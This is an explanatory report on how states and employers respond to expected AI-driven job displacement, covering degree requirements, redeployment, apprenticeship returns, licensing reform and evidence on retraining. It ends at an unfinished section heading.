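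Maryland began removing degree requirements from thousands of state jobs in March 2022. 25 states had made similar commitments by November 2024, 13 under Republican governors and 12 under Democrats. Heck and colleagues analyzed more than 1.4 million job postings from these states, controlling for differences between years, states and occupations. They estimated that each year a policy was in force lowered the share of postings requiring a bachelor's degree by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points, or by 4.7 to 5.0 points when they weighted the postings to match each state's mix of occupations.

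This method compares states that acted early with states that acted later and assumes the timing was random. If the early states were already changing their hiring, the estimate would be too high. Three of the four authors work at Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that campaigns for skills-based hiring and has advised some of the states.

The share of state software jobs open to people without a bachelor's degree rose from 47 to 77 percent in the year after a commitment, and the share for general and operations managers rose from 45 to 66 percent. The change was smaller across a broader set of middle- and high-wage occupations in 18 states, where 67.6 percent of postings were open to people without the degree, compared with an expected 63.3 percent. That difference amounts to about 3,950 additional postings in a year, far fewer than the number of workers McKinsey expects to need a new occupation.

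These are still postings, not hires. The study in the National Governors Association's *New Report* also measured postings, and found that those without degree requirements grew faster in states with such policies than in states without them. Sigelman and colleagues did look at hiring, and classed the State of Minnesota and the City of Denver as leaders and Massachusetts as a backslider. Massachusetts made its formal commitment only in 2023, the last year of their data, so its poor result concerns earlier changes.

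Colorado has published more than most states about how it made the change. It set annual targets, spent $700,000 on staff and other costs, and trained supervisors to identify skills and conduct interviews about past behavior. It also asks managers, on a new form, to put skills first and to tick a box confirming that they have considered dropping the degree requirement. The share of job descriptions reflecting the new approach rose from 31 percent to 48 percent in the year to July 2024.

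Hiring in Colorado seems to have changed too. People without a bachelor's degree made up 36 percent of the state's hires in January 2024 and 54 percent in December, according to Opportunity@Work's *Advocate for skills-first government policies*. This increase is much larger than the one Sigelman and colleagues found at the average firm. But the figures cover only two months and have no comparison group, so a seasonal change in the kinds of jobs the state was filling could explain some of the increase.

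In Colorado, managers who gave up degree requirements often asked for years of experience in the field instead, and some began to ask for particular job titles. This helps someone who has done similar work for a decade without a degree, but not a retail worker trying to enter the field, who may be worse off than before if a degree in any subject used to be enough. A state or company could hire many more people without degrees and still exclude displaced workers from shrinking occupations.

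### Opportunity@Work's playbook

Kutcher and Catlin tell employers to drop unnecessary degree screens. Two weeks before McKinsey's report appeared, Opportunity@Work (2026) released a more detailed policy playbook for skills-based hiring, timed for the midterm elections. It is written mainly for state and local governments and includes wording and procedures that officials can use to drop these screens in their own hiring.

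Opportunity@Work's *Skills-Based Talent Practices* contains a model bill with examples from more than 15 states. The bill has sections on definitions, a review of job classifications, implementation, reporting and funding. The group's *State Approaches to Tear the Paper Ceiling* takes its name from the group's term for the barrier facing people without a bachelor's degree. It recommends combining executive orders, which take effect quickly, with legislation, which is harder for a later governor to undo. It also covers how to work out which degree requirements are necessary. *Drive policy change for a skills-based labor market* sets out the group's broader agenda, which includes licensing, apprenticeships and support for private employers.

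The playbook isn't independent support for McKinsey's proposal, because Opportunity@Work and McKinsey work together. Opportunity@Work helped with the research on career moves that McKinsey began in 2019, and McKinsey has described their joint work with the governments of Colorado and Utah.

Its sections on funding and reporting address weaknesses in what states have done. Of the 25 states that Heck and colleagues studied, only 4 had set aside money for the change and 8 had created a task force. Reporting would be most useful if states published the education and previous occupation of the people they hired, since the number of postings without a degree requirement doesn't show whether a displaced clerk or cashier got one of the jobs.

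## What can an employer do for staff whose jobs are shrinking?

An employer that is cutting jobs in one department can retrain the people affected for vacancies elsewhere in the company. Human resources departments call this internal redeployment. It avoids one difficulty of skills-based hiring, because managers have already seen these people work and don't have to judge them from a test or a résumé.

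Kutcher and Catlin argue that a company creates its own talent shortage if it lays off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another. Jesuthasan (2026) had made a similar complaint in August in *Your future workforce already works for you*, writing that when executives talk about AI, they too often focus on job cuts and on hiring new people with digital skills. Kutcher and Catlin also claim that apprenticeships and similar measures cost less than hiring a credentialed outsider, but they give no figures.

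### From a shrinking job to an open one

The company starts by comparing the jobs it expects to lose with the jobs it expects to fill. Suppose it employs 100 administrative assistants, will need only 60 in two years, and expects 25 openings for project coordinators. At most 25 of the 40 surplus assistants can become coordinators, so at least 15 will need a different job. A company that is shrinking everywhere will have few openings for these workers, even if it trains them well.

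Next, the employer works out what each candidate would have to learn. McKinsey's pathway grades describe a typical assistant, but an employer can find out that one assistant has already run an office move and that another has never managed a budget. It then trains the candidates, ideally while their old jobs still exist so that they keep earning, and holds vacancies open for those who finish.

Many companies struggle with this comparison. Few have an accurate, detailed inventory of their employees' skills, McKinsey partners wrote in Fortune (2022). *AI is speeding workforce turnover* (Ni, 2026) describes a survey in which 77 percent of human resources leaders believed that better redeployment would reduce the need for layoffs, but more than half of those leaders lacked the infrastructure for it.

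Managers can be an obstacle too. According to LHH's *Where internal mobility breaks down (and what strong programs do differently)* (2026), 91 percent of organizations have considered moving employees into open roles before layoffs, but 70 percent call their own programs ineffective. Managers' support can understandably be inconsistent when a move affects their own team, since a manager who releases a good assistant early loses a worker while another division benefits.

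### Insiders and outsiders in the same job

The survey in Ni's article also seems to support the claim about cost. Among human resources leaders whose organizations track rehiring costs, 73 percent said firing and rehiring was more expensive than redeployment. But these are opinions, and the survey comes from the Adecco Group and its subsidiary LHH, which sell redeployment services.

Personnel records are better evidence. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) used records on 5,260 workers in the US investment banking arm of a financial company from 2003 to 2009. It compared people who entered similar jobs from inside and outside the bank, allowing for differences in rank, function, department and location.

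People hired from outside initially earned about 18 percent more than people promoted into similar jobs, but they received lower performance ratings for their first two years, after which the ratings converged. At any given time, the outside hires were about 61 percent more likely to lose the job and 21 percent more likely to leave by choice.

Bidwell attributes the difference in performance to firm-specific skills, which are useful only at one employer, such as knowing how its systems work and whom to ask for help. The difference in pay has more to do with information. The bank knew less about outsiders, so it chose people with more education and experience, and outsiders may have wanted extra pay for the risk that the job would not suit them. In line with this, outsiders who were referred by an employee, and so probably knew more about the job, accepted about 4 percent less in total pay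 than other outsiders.

An assistant who becomes a coordinator in another division changes both rank and department. People who changed both at the bank performed worse than other insiders and often no better than outsiders. But Bidwell's estimates imply that their total pay started about 23 percent below that of outsiders. They were also less likely to leave. The evidence on this group is limited, because such moves accounted for only 3 percent of the years of work in the data.

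There are two other reasons for caution. The bank promoted people who had earned it, whereas a company redeploying its clerks would choose from everyone whose job was disappearing. Bidwell also left out the cost of preparing insiders for their new jobs, which could cancel much of the saving.

### What employers get back from apprenticeships

Evaluations of apprenticeships help fill that gap. A registered apprenticeship is a paid training program that meets federal or state standards. It includes at least 2,000 hours of learning on the job with a mentor, along with classroom instruction and a pay rise, and ends in a credential that other employers recognize.

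*Do Employers Earn Positive Returns to Investments in Apprenticeship?* (Kuehn, Mills De La Rosa and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 68 employers in the American Apprenticeship Initiative, a federal grant program. The program is relevant to McKinsey's proposal because 53 percent of its apprentices already worked for the employer that trained them.

The researchers added up apprentices' pay, tuition, mentors' lost time and other costs, then subtracted the total from the value of what the apprentices produced. They had to estimate that value from wages, and tried three methods. The table shows the median gain or loss per apprentice, from the start of training until five years after it ended.

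| Wage used to value an apprentice's work | Counting the work alone | Adding indirect benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of a qualified worker the employer could have hired | −$7,700 | +$15,700 |
| That wage or the apprentice's own wage after finishing, whichever is higher | −$4,900 | +$17,800 |
| Mentor's wage | Almost +$12,000 | More than +$49,000 |

On the middle estimate, the median employer earned a return of 44.3 percent, or $1.44 back for each dollar spent. A quarter of employers lost 7.4 percent or more, and another quarter gained at least 120.7 percent.

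The positive result in that estimate depends on indirect benefits, which include lower turnover, greater loyalty and a better supply of skilled workers. Kuehn and colleagues asked employers to rate ten such benefits, each at up to 200 percent of the apprentice's gain in productivity. In principle, an employer could report indirect benefits worth 20 times that gain, although the researchers spread the total over all the apprentices in a group. Some of the benefits overlap, since loyal workers are less likely to leave. The organizations that received the grants nominated the employers, so the sample was not random.

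A wider review, the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Return on Investment (ROI) to Employers from Registered Apprenticeships* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. In it, the economist Kevin Hollenbeck put the most rigorous estimates of employers' returns at 40 to 90 percent. Hollenbeck also worked on the survey of 68 employers, so the review and the survey are not fully independent.

### A worked comparison

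Suppose a coordinator's work is worth $60,000 a year to the company, and an assistant who has trained for the job earns that amount. An outsider who does equally good work earns 18 percent more, or $70,800, and costs $6,000 to recruit.

Training the assistant takes a year and costs $15,000 more than the assistant produces in that time. This is about the middle of the range in Kuehn and colleagues, whose estimates of the median shortfall during training run from $6,931 to $22,606. Over three years, the extra costs are:

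- Assistant: $15,000 for training.
- Outsider: 3 × $10,800 in extra pay + $6,000 for recruitment = $38,400.

Training the assistant saves $23,400. Most of the saving depends on the pay gap, which comes from an investment bank and may be smaller for coordinators. If the outsider earned only 5 percent more, the extra cost of hiring them would be 3 × $3,000 + $6,000 = $15,000, and the company would save nothing.

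The comparison also assumes that the assistant finishes the training. Completion rates averaged 86 percent at the surveyed employers but only 51 percent among apprentices nationally. If a company had to train two assistants to get one coordinator, it could spend up to $30,000. At the top of the range it could spend about $45,000, which is more than the outsider would cost.

Including severance pay, which this example leaves out, would make training look better. But Kuehn and colleagues deducted grant money from employers' costs, so a company without a grant might face a larger shortfall. Kutcher and Catlin's claim is plausible for a company that can wait a year and would otherwise have to pay well above its own pay scale, but it isn't true of every vacancy.

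### Why might companies still train too little?

In this example, the company saves money largely because it pays the assistant less than it would pay an outside hire. But once trained, the assistant can apply to another company and ask for the higher salary. The first company would then have paid for training that benefits a rival, a problem often called poaching.

The standard theory, set out by the economist Gary Becker in the 1960s, distinguishes specific training, which is useful at only one employer, from general training, which is useful at many. Training in project scheduling is mostly general. If employers compete freely for workers, a trained worker's pay rises to match the full value of the new skill. An employer that pays for the training therefore gains nothing from it and has no reason to offer it.

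Even a pay rise that matches only part of the added output can deter an employer from training a worker. Suppose training costs $12,000 and adds $6,000 a year to the worker's output for five years, at any employer. The net gain is $30,000 − $12,000 = $18,000. If the worker's pay rises by $3,000 a year, the employer keeps the other $3,000 only while the worker stays. With a 20 percent chance of leaving at the end of each year, the worker stays for an average of about 3.4 of the five years. The employer can expect to get back about $10,100, less than it spent, so it turns down training that would have been worthwhile overall.

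Becker himself replied that workers could pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. That might suit a young apprentice who lives at home, but it works poorly for a clerk who has to pay rent.

In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that employers may pay for general training when workers can't easily get the full value of their skills elsewhere, perhaps because rivals can't see what workers have learned or because changing jobs is difficult. The employer then keeps part of the gain from the training. It may still train too little, because it ignores the benefit to the worker's future employers.

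In the apprenticeship survey, about nine in ten of the apprentices who finished stayed with the employer that had trained them. Poaching may therefore be a modest problem, although many had finished only recently and some could have left later.

The U.S. Department of Labor review treats high returns as a sign that employers underinvest in apprenticeships, and suggests that more would offer them if they knew about the returns. But the employers that already run apprenticeships probably have the most to gain, and others might see lower returns. On the middle estimate, only 44 percent of the surveyed employers recovered their costs from apprentices' work alone, so a company that doubts the indirect benefits has a sensible reason not to offer them.

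Employers and workers can also have different interests when it comes to credentials. A registered apprenticeship gives a worker proof of skill to show other companies, which makes it easier for them to hire the worker away. *The Impact of Registered and Unregistered Apprenticeship* (Deutsch, Kuehn and colleagues, 2025) found that registered apprentices earned $3,230 to $4,693 more per quarter than similar jobseekers or community college students about two years after enrolling. Existing employees also gained significantly in registered programs, but their results in unregistered programs were mixed. Employers choose their apprentices, so part of the difference may reflect whom they chose. Still, the training that helps a worker most may be the kind an employer has least reason to fund, which is one argument for the tax breaks that Kutcher and Catlin suggest.

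### What should a company measure?

According to Estrada, MGI recommends that a company track not only cost savings but also whether employees move into new roles, whether it fills more vacancies internally, and how workers fare. A company that tracks only cost savings could count a round of layoffs as a success even if it later spent the money on recruiting.

An employer can best measure redeployment as the share of workers in shrinking jobs who move to other jobs at the company. If 40 assistants lose their posts and 20 have another job at the company a year later, the redeployment rate is 50 percent. A simple count of moves would include employees who were never at risk.

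The share of vacancies filled internally shows whether managers look at existing staff before they advertise, but it is a poor measure of moves between divisions. At the bank Bidwell studied, about two-thirds of the years of work were in jobs that people had entered from inside the bank, though most of those people had been promoted within their own unit. The share could also rise because a company had stopped recruiting from outside, even if no more employees than before moved into new jobs.

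How workers fare is the hardest of the three to define. The company could compare workers' pay before and after the move to see whether redeployment had cost them money, and check their performance and retention after two years to see whether they had been well matched to their new jobs. It would also have to track the people it laid off. Otherwise it could report good results by redeploying its strongest staff and dismissing the rest.

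### Companies that have retrained their staff

Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, is one of the closest matches to McKinsey's example. Reuters reported in June 2023 that a chatbot had handled 47 percent of customers' queries to Ingka's call centers over two years, and that the company had trained 8,500 call center workers as interior design advisers since 2021. Sales by telephone and video, which include design advice, came to €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, or 3.3 percent of the total.

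These results are encouraging but incomplete by MGI's measures. The number trained doesn't show how many settled into a new job, and the sales figure doesn't show what the advisers earned or how much they sold.

There is even less evidence for more recent examples. Ni praises the Chinese retailer JD.com for putting redeployment ahead of layoffs and for training manual workers to maintain robots and run automated warehouses, but gives no figures on how they fared. In the US, the chipmaker Micron held its first graduation for registered apprentices in August 2025, when six people qualified as industrial manufacturing technicians (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). Apprentices can be new recruits as well as existing staff, so the number of graduates does not show how many people moved out of shrinking jobs.

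## What can states change about credentials that the law requires?

State law decides who may work as a nurse, so an employer can't train a home health aide to be one the way it can train an administrative assistant to be a project coordinator. Legal requirements like this apply to 38 percent of growing jobs. Kutcher and Catlin write that these requirements are concentrated where safety and public trust are at stake.

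McKinsey asks states to abolish or reduce licensing requirements. It also wants them to make credentials modular and stackable, which would keep the requirements but let people meet them in stages.

### How occupational licensing works

An occupational license is permission that a person must have by law to do a certain job. State legislatures and licensing boards set the requirements, according to the Knee Center (2024), which studies regulation at West Virginia University. They usually require some mix of education, experience and an exam. A certification, such as the one many employers want from project managers, comes from a private body, and people may legally work without it.

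In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, held a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Only about 5 percent of workers needed one in 1950, write Johnson and Kleiner (2018), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*

| Occupational group | McKinsey's forecast | Workers with a license, 2025 |
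|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Shrinking | 8.9% |
| Sales | Shrinking | 14.7% |
| Transportation and material moving | Shrinking | 15.6% |
| Construction and extraction | Growing | 16.3% |
| Management | Growing | 18.0% |
| Healthcare support | Growing | 33.4% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | Growing | 71.3% |

Licensing is therefore mainly an obstacle to entering healthcare. Managers and construction workers are only slightly more likely to hold a license than people in sales or transportation. In some building trades, such as carpentry, usually only the contractor needs a license, but many states license each electrician.

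Some states license many more occupations than others. Timmons, Trudeau and Seevers (2026) examined 246 occupations in the *2026 State Occupational Licensing Index* for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank critical of licensing. Wyoming licenses 100 of them and Oregon 148. About 50 of the occupations, including registered nurses, barbers and real estate agents, require a license in all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

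### Does licensing do more harm than good?

The main argument for licensing is that customers can't easily judge some services. A patient can't test a nurse's knowledge before treatment, and a mistake could do permanent harm. With licensing, patients know that a nurse has at least a minimum of training. Critics reply that the requirements also keep out people who could do the job well, and that license holders can charge more when they have fewer competitors.

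In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others don't, and found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. An earlier version of their study put the fall in employment at 29 percent, according to the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers were willing to pay more for the work of license holders, which offset 80 percent of the price increase. If licensing added $10 to a bill, customers would value the service $8 more and be $2 worse off. For workers, higher wages made up for only 60 percent of what licensing cost them. Overall, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation by 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

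These results support removing license requirements, but only for occupations that some states already leave unlicensed. They provide little evidence about nursing, because every state requires nurses to have a license.

Stricter rules also seem to matter most in low-wage jobs. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, compared occupations within the same state and year between 2017 and 2022. A 10 percent increase in regulatory restrictions was associated with a 3.3 percent rise in hourly wages and a 4.4 percent fall in employment. The restrictions might not have caused all of these changes, because legislators may have tightened rules in occupations that were already changing for other reasons.

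The Boston Fed's *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility in New England* estimates that licensing reduces moves between occupations by 24 percent, the finding closest to McKinsey's concern. Fees and minimum levels of education and age account for the effect, which suggests that a state might start by cutting back those requirements. A fee or a diploma requirement could stop a 45-year-old clerk from changing occupations, though a minimum age wouldn't.

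Licensing can also make it harder to move to another state. Johnson and Kleiner studied 22 licensed occupations, some with a national exam and others with a separate exam in each state. Because some occupations may attract people who dislike moving, they also used data on people who moved long distances. In an early version of the study, they found that people in occupations with state exams were 36 percent less likely than other workers to move between states. People in occupations with national exams showed no such difference.

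This effect is large, but it applies to a small part of the workforce. Licensing explains only a small part of the long decline in Americans' moves between states, according to the version published in 2020. An earlier summary published by the Cato Institute put licensing's share of the decline at about 4 percent, compared with 10 percent for population aging.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, contrasts the 36 percent estimate with a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics paper that found no effect on net migration. The two findings may be compatible, because net migration is arrivals minus departures. If licensing stopped 1,000 people from entering a state and 1,000 from leaving it, net migration wouldn't change.

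The Boston Fed acknowledges that the evidence on quality is mixed. Stricter requirements for teachers, for example, might screen out the weakest candidates but also drive good ones into other careers. *Two-way Clustering Robust Variance Estimator in Quantile Regression Models* (2026), a statistics paper that uses teacher licensing as its example, found little evidence that stricter requirements reduce quality among the strongest teachers. This weakens one argument against licensing, but it doesn't show that the requirements protect pupils.

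### Repealing or reducing requirements

The simplest change a state can make is to repeal a licensing requirement. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of their index, Timmons and colleagues counted six repeals and seven new licenses. Four of the repeals were for natural hair braiding, in New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wyoming. Ohio also stopped licensing ocularists, who make artificial eyes, and Iowa stopped licensing dental assistants. The new licenses include those for pharmacy technicians in Pennsylvania and genetic counselors in Mississippi and Nevada. The total number of licenses therefore did not fall, and most of the repeals were in occupations too small to absorb many displaced workers.

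States have been much more active in changing what a license requires. To become a certified public accountant, a candidate traditionally needed 150 hours of college credit, which usually takes five years, plus a year of experience and a passing exam score. In January 2025, Ohio passed a law offering another route. About 42 states had done the same by June 2026, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), which the site keeps up to date. The new route typically requires a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the same exam, so the candidate spends a year earning a salary instead of paying tuition.

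This reform may help an accounting graduate who can't afford a fifth year, but it does little for a bookkeeper without a degree. Employers can also keep asking for what the law no longer requires. Steven Zuniga, a student in Chicago, told CFO Dive that recruiters still seemed to want candidates with 150 hours. Robert Harris, a graduate, worried that less education could lower the quality of audits.

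Delaware is trying a broader approach. Governor Matthew Meyer signed the State of Delaware's *Executive Order #27* (2026) in August. It requires officials to choose at least five licensing boards for review and recommend changes within 150 days, by mid-January 2027. Officials must propose cutting training hours set by regulation to the national median or below, unless documented evidence shows that health or safety requires more. They must also propose ways for people to qualify by showing competence or equivalent experience.

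The order can't change requirements written into statute, and it only urges boards to cooperate. The national median is a convenient benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much training a job needs, since most states could be requiring too much or too little.

A state can also change scope of practice, the tasks that each occupation may perform. If only nurses may give patients medicine, a nursing home needs a nurse for every round of pills. A state that lets trained aides do it creates a job between aide and nurse. South Carolina recently added a training-based credential for medication assistants, which Timmons and colleagues count as a new license. License counts can therefore be misleading. In Alabama, which has no separate license for acupuncturists, only physicians may practice acupuncture, so adding a license could make the work easier to enter.

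### Accepting licenses from other states

Twenty-eight states have adopted universal recognition, under which licensing boards accept many kinds of license from other states. West Virginia and North Dakota adopted it in 2025, and no state did in the following year. *Universal recognition April 2025 update* (Timmons, 2025) classifies 18 of the laws as strong. The other ten let boards refuse applicants whose original licensing requirements were not similar enough to the new state's. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing rules, counts only 20 states with universal recognition and points out that applicants may still have to pay fees or take exams.

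Recognition isn't automatic, so a hairdresser who moves to another state still has to apply to its board. Opponents argue that poorly designed laws can weaken standards, according to *What is universal license recognition* by Thentia, which sells software to licensing boards. Supporters reply that boards can still check an applicant's disciplinary and criminal record, as the Washington Policy Center notes.

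States that join an interstate compact agree on common rules for one profession that make it easier for license holders to work across state lines. The compacts for nurses and for physicians each have more than 40 members, according to PolicyRisk.

Johnson and Kleiner found that lawyers moved between states more often after states agreed to accept one another's licenses, which is some evidence that such agreements work. But recognition and compacts don't help people qualify for a license in the first place, and a displaced clerk or cashier usually doesn't have one. They could help a licensed worker whose local employer closes, or bring more nurses to a state that is short of them, but these are different problems from moving 11 million people into new occupations.

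### Home health aides

The dishwasher who wants to become a home health aide is a better test of pruning credential requirements, because the federal government and the states both regulate the training. Aides at agencies certified by Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, must have at least 75 hours of training, including 16 hours of supervised practice. They also need 12 more hours each year, according to PHI (2016), a research and advocacy group for care workers. Private companies that take no money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, don't have to meet these rules, according to the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University.

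Many states, including Florida, Georgia and Michigan, require only the federal minimum training for home health aides. Seventeen require more, according to the University of California, San Francisco. PHI's *Home Health Aide Training Requirements by State* lists 120 hours in California and Illinois, 140 in Alaska and 180 in Maine.

At 40 hours a week, the federal minimum of 75 hours takes about two weeks, and Maine's requirement of 180 hours takes four and a half. If Maine adopted the federal minimum, a new aide would train for 105 fewer hours. Someone who could otherwise earn $15 an hour would lose $1,575 less in wages during training. Florida has no hours above the federal minimum to cut. Repealing a state license would not remove the federal requirement. Only 11 states have a specific license for home health aides, but Medicare-certified agencies in the other states must still follow the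 75-hour rule.

Shorter training could put patients at risk. Aides often work alone in the homes of frail people, with no colleague to notice a mistake, and the dishwasher starts with about a fifth of the required skills. In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended raising the federal minimum to at least 120 hours for both home health aides and nursing assistants. A state that requires more hours than the federal minimum could reduce the risk by keeping its standard but letting people test out of the extra hours, which would help someone who has already cared for an elderly parent.

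Training requirements may not be the main reason agencies lack aides. Ruffini, Shen and Truskinovsky (2026) found in *Who enters and who exits direct care jobs in long-term care settings?* that fewer than half of direct care workers were still in long-term care a year later, as reported by Tanner (2026) in *Elderly Paying the Price for America’s Home Care Workers Leaving*. Those who left home care for another industry gained nearly $3 an hour, or about $6,000 a year for a full-time worker. Cutting a few weeks of training would make it easier to become an aide but would not give aides much reason to stay.

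### From aide to nurse

Stackable credentials could make the job more attractive by giving aides a way to move up. Modular courses allow this by dividing training into units that count toward more than one credential.

Nursing assistant is the obvious next job for a home health aide. The federal minimum for both jobs is 75 hours of training, though about 30 states require more for nursing assistants. Steve Edelstein of PHI, quoted in I Advance Senior Care's *More states require CNAs to exceed training minimums than home health aides*, said the two groups provide "essentially the same care and services." Even so, an aide may have to start training over to become a nursing assistant.

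Suppose a state requires 75 hours of training for aides and 120 for nursing assistants. Someone who takes the two courses separately trains for 195 hours. If 60 of the aide's hours covered material also taught in the nursing assistant course and the state counted them, the second course would take 60 hours and the total would fall to 135. The worker could earn an aide's wage between the two courses and would end up with the credential many employers prefer.

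The next step is much larger. A licensed practical nurse usually trains for about a year, and a registered nurse normally needs an associate or bachelor's degree. Sixty hours would make little difference to either. For stacking to work at this level, colleges would have to give credit for earlier training, and nursing boards would have to approve programs that did so.

Bahr and May-Trifiletti (2024) found that 41 percent of people who earned a certificate in Colorado and 44 percent in Ohio went on to another credential. Inside Higher Ed reported that about half of those who continued in Colorado, and three-fifths in Ohio, completed an associate or bachelor's degree. These figures imply that roughly a fifth of all certificate earners in Colorado and a quarter in Ohio went on to earn a degree. Adding a degree to a certificate tends to raise pay more than adding a second certificate.

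Low-income certificate earners were more likely than others to earn a second credential. In Colorado, 39 percent of them had one within three years, compared with 33 percent of those with higher incomes. In Ohio the figures were 43 and 36 percent. These percentages leave out people who started a first certificate but never finished it.

They may also be too optimistic for home health aides, who often train in short courses outside the college credit system. According to Rutgers, the biggest influence on whether people continued was whether their first course carried college credit. Daugherty, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found in *Building Ohio's Workforce Through Stackable Credentials* that few people in Ohio with a noncredit certificate went on to a credential that carried credit.

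Designing courses to stack seems to help a little. RAND's *Stacking Certificates and Degrees* (2023) describes a study of California colleges in which students who finished a certificate were 10 to 16 percent more likely to go on to another credential if the program was designed to stack. If 40 percent would have continued anyway, an increase of that size would bring the share to 44 to 46 percent. Some of the difference may come from ambitious students choosing these programs. For aides, a state could start by having its public colleges award credit for approved aide training, since most people who take a course without credit stop there.

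## What retraining does the report ask for, and does retraining work?

Even with easier licensing, the dishwasher who wants to become a home health aide would lack most of the required skills, and an employer, college or training agency would have to teach them. McKinsey's forecast implies far more training than that, because most people who stay in their occupation would also have to learn new tasks.

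### Three kinds of skill

Ramírez and colleagues divide the skills that help workers into three kinds. Essential skills widen the range of jobs open to a person, and enabling skills lead to better-paid jobs. Empowering skills, such as AI fluency, adaptability and curiosity, prepare people to keep adapting as work changes.

The administrative assistant's move to project manager can illustrate the other two kinds of skill. Many office jobs involve scheduling and documenting decisions, so these would plausibly count as essential skills. Forecasting and quality management look more like enabling skills, because the assistant needs them to earn the higher salary. A college can teach forecasting and test whether students have learned it, but it is much less clear how it would teach curiosity.

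Demand for AI fluency has risen elevenfold since 2022, according to the report, while demand for adaptability has risen fivefold and demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the comparison starts when few employers had reason to ask for AI fluency.

Demand for a skill can grow quickly and still account for few job postings. Suppose that in 2022, 1 posting in 1,000 listed AI fluency and 20 in 1,000 listed adaptability. An elevenfold rise would bring AI fluency to 11 postings in 1,000, while a fivefold rise would bring adaptability to 100. The increase for adaptability would be eight times as large.

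The elevenfold rise is good evidence that employers' interest in AI skills is growing quickly. It doesn't show how many jobs require those skills, whether the skills raise pay or whether a course can teach them. If the figures come from job postings, as such figures usually do, they are also weak evidence of whom employers hire. When employers dropped degree requirements from postings, the wording changed much more than the hiring.

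### New tasks for most workers

The report estimates that more than 70 percent of workers could need some reinvention. This estimate depends on the report's threshold for new tasks, which is 15 percent of working time, or six hours in a 40-hour week. Ramírez and colleagues expect most occupations to change, whether employment in them grows, shrinks or stays the same.

The threshold measures time, not difficulty. A bookkeeper who spends six hours a week checking entries made by software would pass it, and so would a machinist who spends six hours programming a robot, though the bookkeeper might need an afternoon's instruction and the machinist several months. The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people need a course.

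Most of the learning will probably have to happen at work, because the estimate covers roughly 110 million people, while the main federal training program gives out about 200,000 training vouchers a year. Most research on retraining concerns job seekers, so it offers little evidence about how well employers can teach new tasks to the staff they keep.

### Designing courses backward and publishing earnings

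Kutcher and Catlin want colleges and training agencies to design programs "backward" from what growing occupations require, and to publish what graduates earn.

To retrain the packager who wants to work in production fabrication, a college would list the skills that a fabrication job's tasks involve, then teach only those that packagers lack, such as mechanical assembly. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, has long worked in a similar way. It develops courses of two to eight weeks at the request of particular employers.

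Colleges would still have to decide which occupations are growing. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, found that heavy truck driving was the most common occupation among people leaving federally funded training between 2017 and 2023, at 16 percent. McKinsey expects transportation to be among the fields that decline most. A program can meet employers' present needs and still prepare people for a shrinking occupation, but if a college relies on a forecast for 2035, the forecast may be wrong.

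Published earnings would give applicants information that many now lack. Jacobs and Canedy cite research by the economist David Deming, who found that people with a federal voucher choose from more than 75,000 programs without comparable data on results. The 2014 law behind the vouchers, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), was supposed to give the public more access to such data.

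Earnings alone can mislead, however. Suppose graduates of a coding course earn $60,000 but would have earned $57,000 without it, while graduates of a nursing assistant course earn $34,000 instead of $26,000. The coding course would look better in the published figures, although the nursing assistant course raised earnings by $5,000 more. A college could also improve its figure by turning away applicants with poor prospects or leaving out students who quit.

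Comparing pay before and after a course can overstate the effect of training. People often enroll just after losing a job or some of their hours, when their earnings are unusually low, and many would have recovered anyway. Economists call this drop in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip. More than three-quarters of the WIOA trainees whom Jacobs and Canedy studied earned more afterward. However, the trainees had started with about half the earnings of participants who did not train, and the researchers attribute part of the gain to this kind of recovery.

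### The national experiment

Random assignment avoids the problem because chance decides who is offered training, so the groups are otherwise alike. The main national test is an experiment that the US Department of Labor launched in 2008. The research firm Mathematica reported the results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). The experiment covered two programs under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that preceded WIOA. One served adults in general, and the other served dislocated workers, mainly people laid off and unlikely to return to their old line of work.

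The researchers selected 28 local areas at random, so that the results would represent nearly the whole country. Between November 2011 and April 2013 they enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers and assigned them to three groups:

- The first could receive every service, including funding for training.
- The second could get individual help from staff, but no training money from the programs for 15 months.
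- The third could use only the basic services that job centers offer to everyone.

The individual help was effective. In its 2018 summary of the same report, the U.S. Department of Labor called the evidence on training inconclusive but said it suggested training had no positive effect in the first 30 months.

The evidence was inconclusive because the two groups trained at similar rates. People without program funding could pay for a course another way, and many who could get the funding never used it. If 40 percent of people with access to the funding and 30 percent of those without it took a course, and each course raised earnings by $2,000 a year, average earnings in the two groups would differ by only $200. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance even in a large experiment.

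Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Trainees who completed a course typically finished about eight months after joining the study, which left nearly two years for higher earnings to appear in the surveys. But the labor market was still weak after the Great Recession, and the Department of Labor acknowledges that the findings might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding. The department thinks they probably also apply to WIOA, because the programs still offer similar services to similar people.

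### The average of 56 trials

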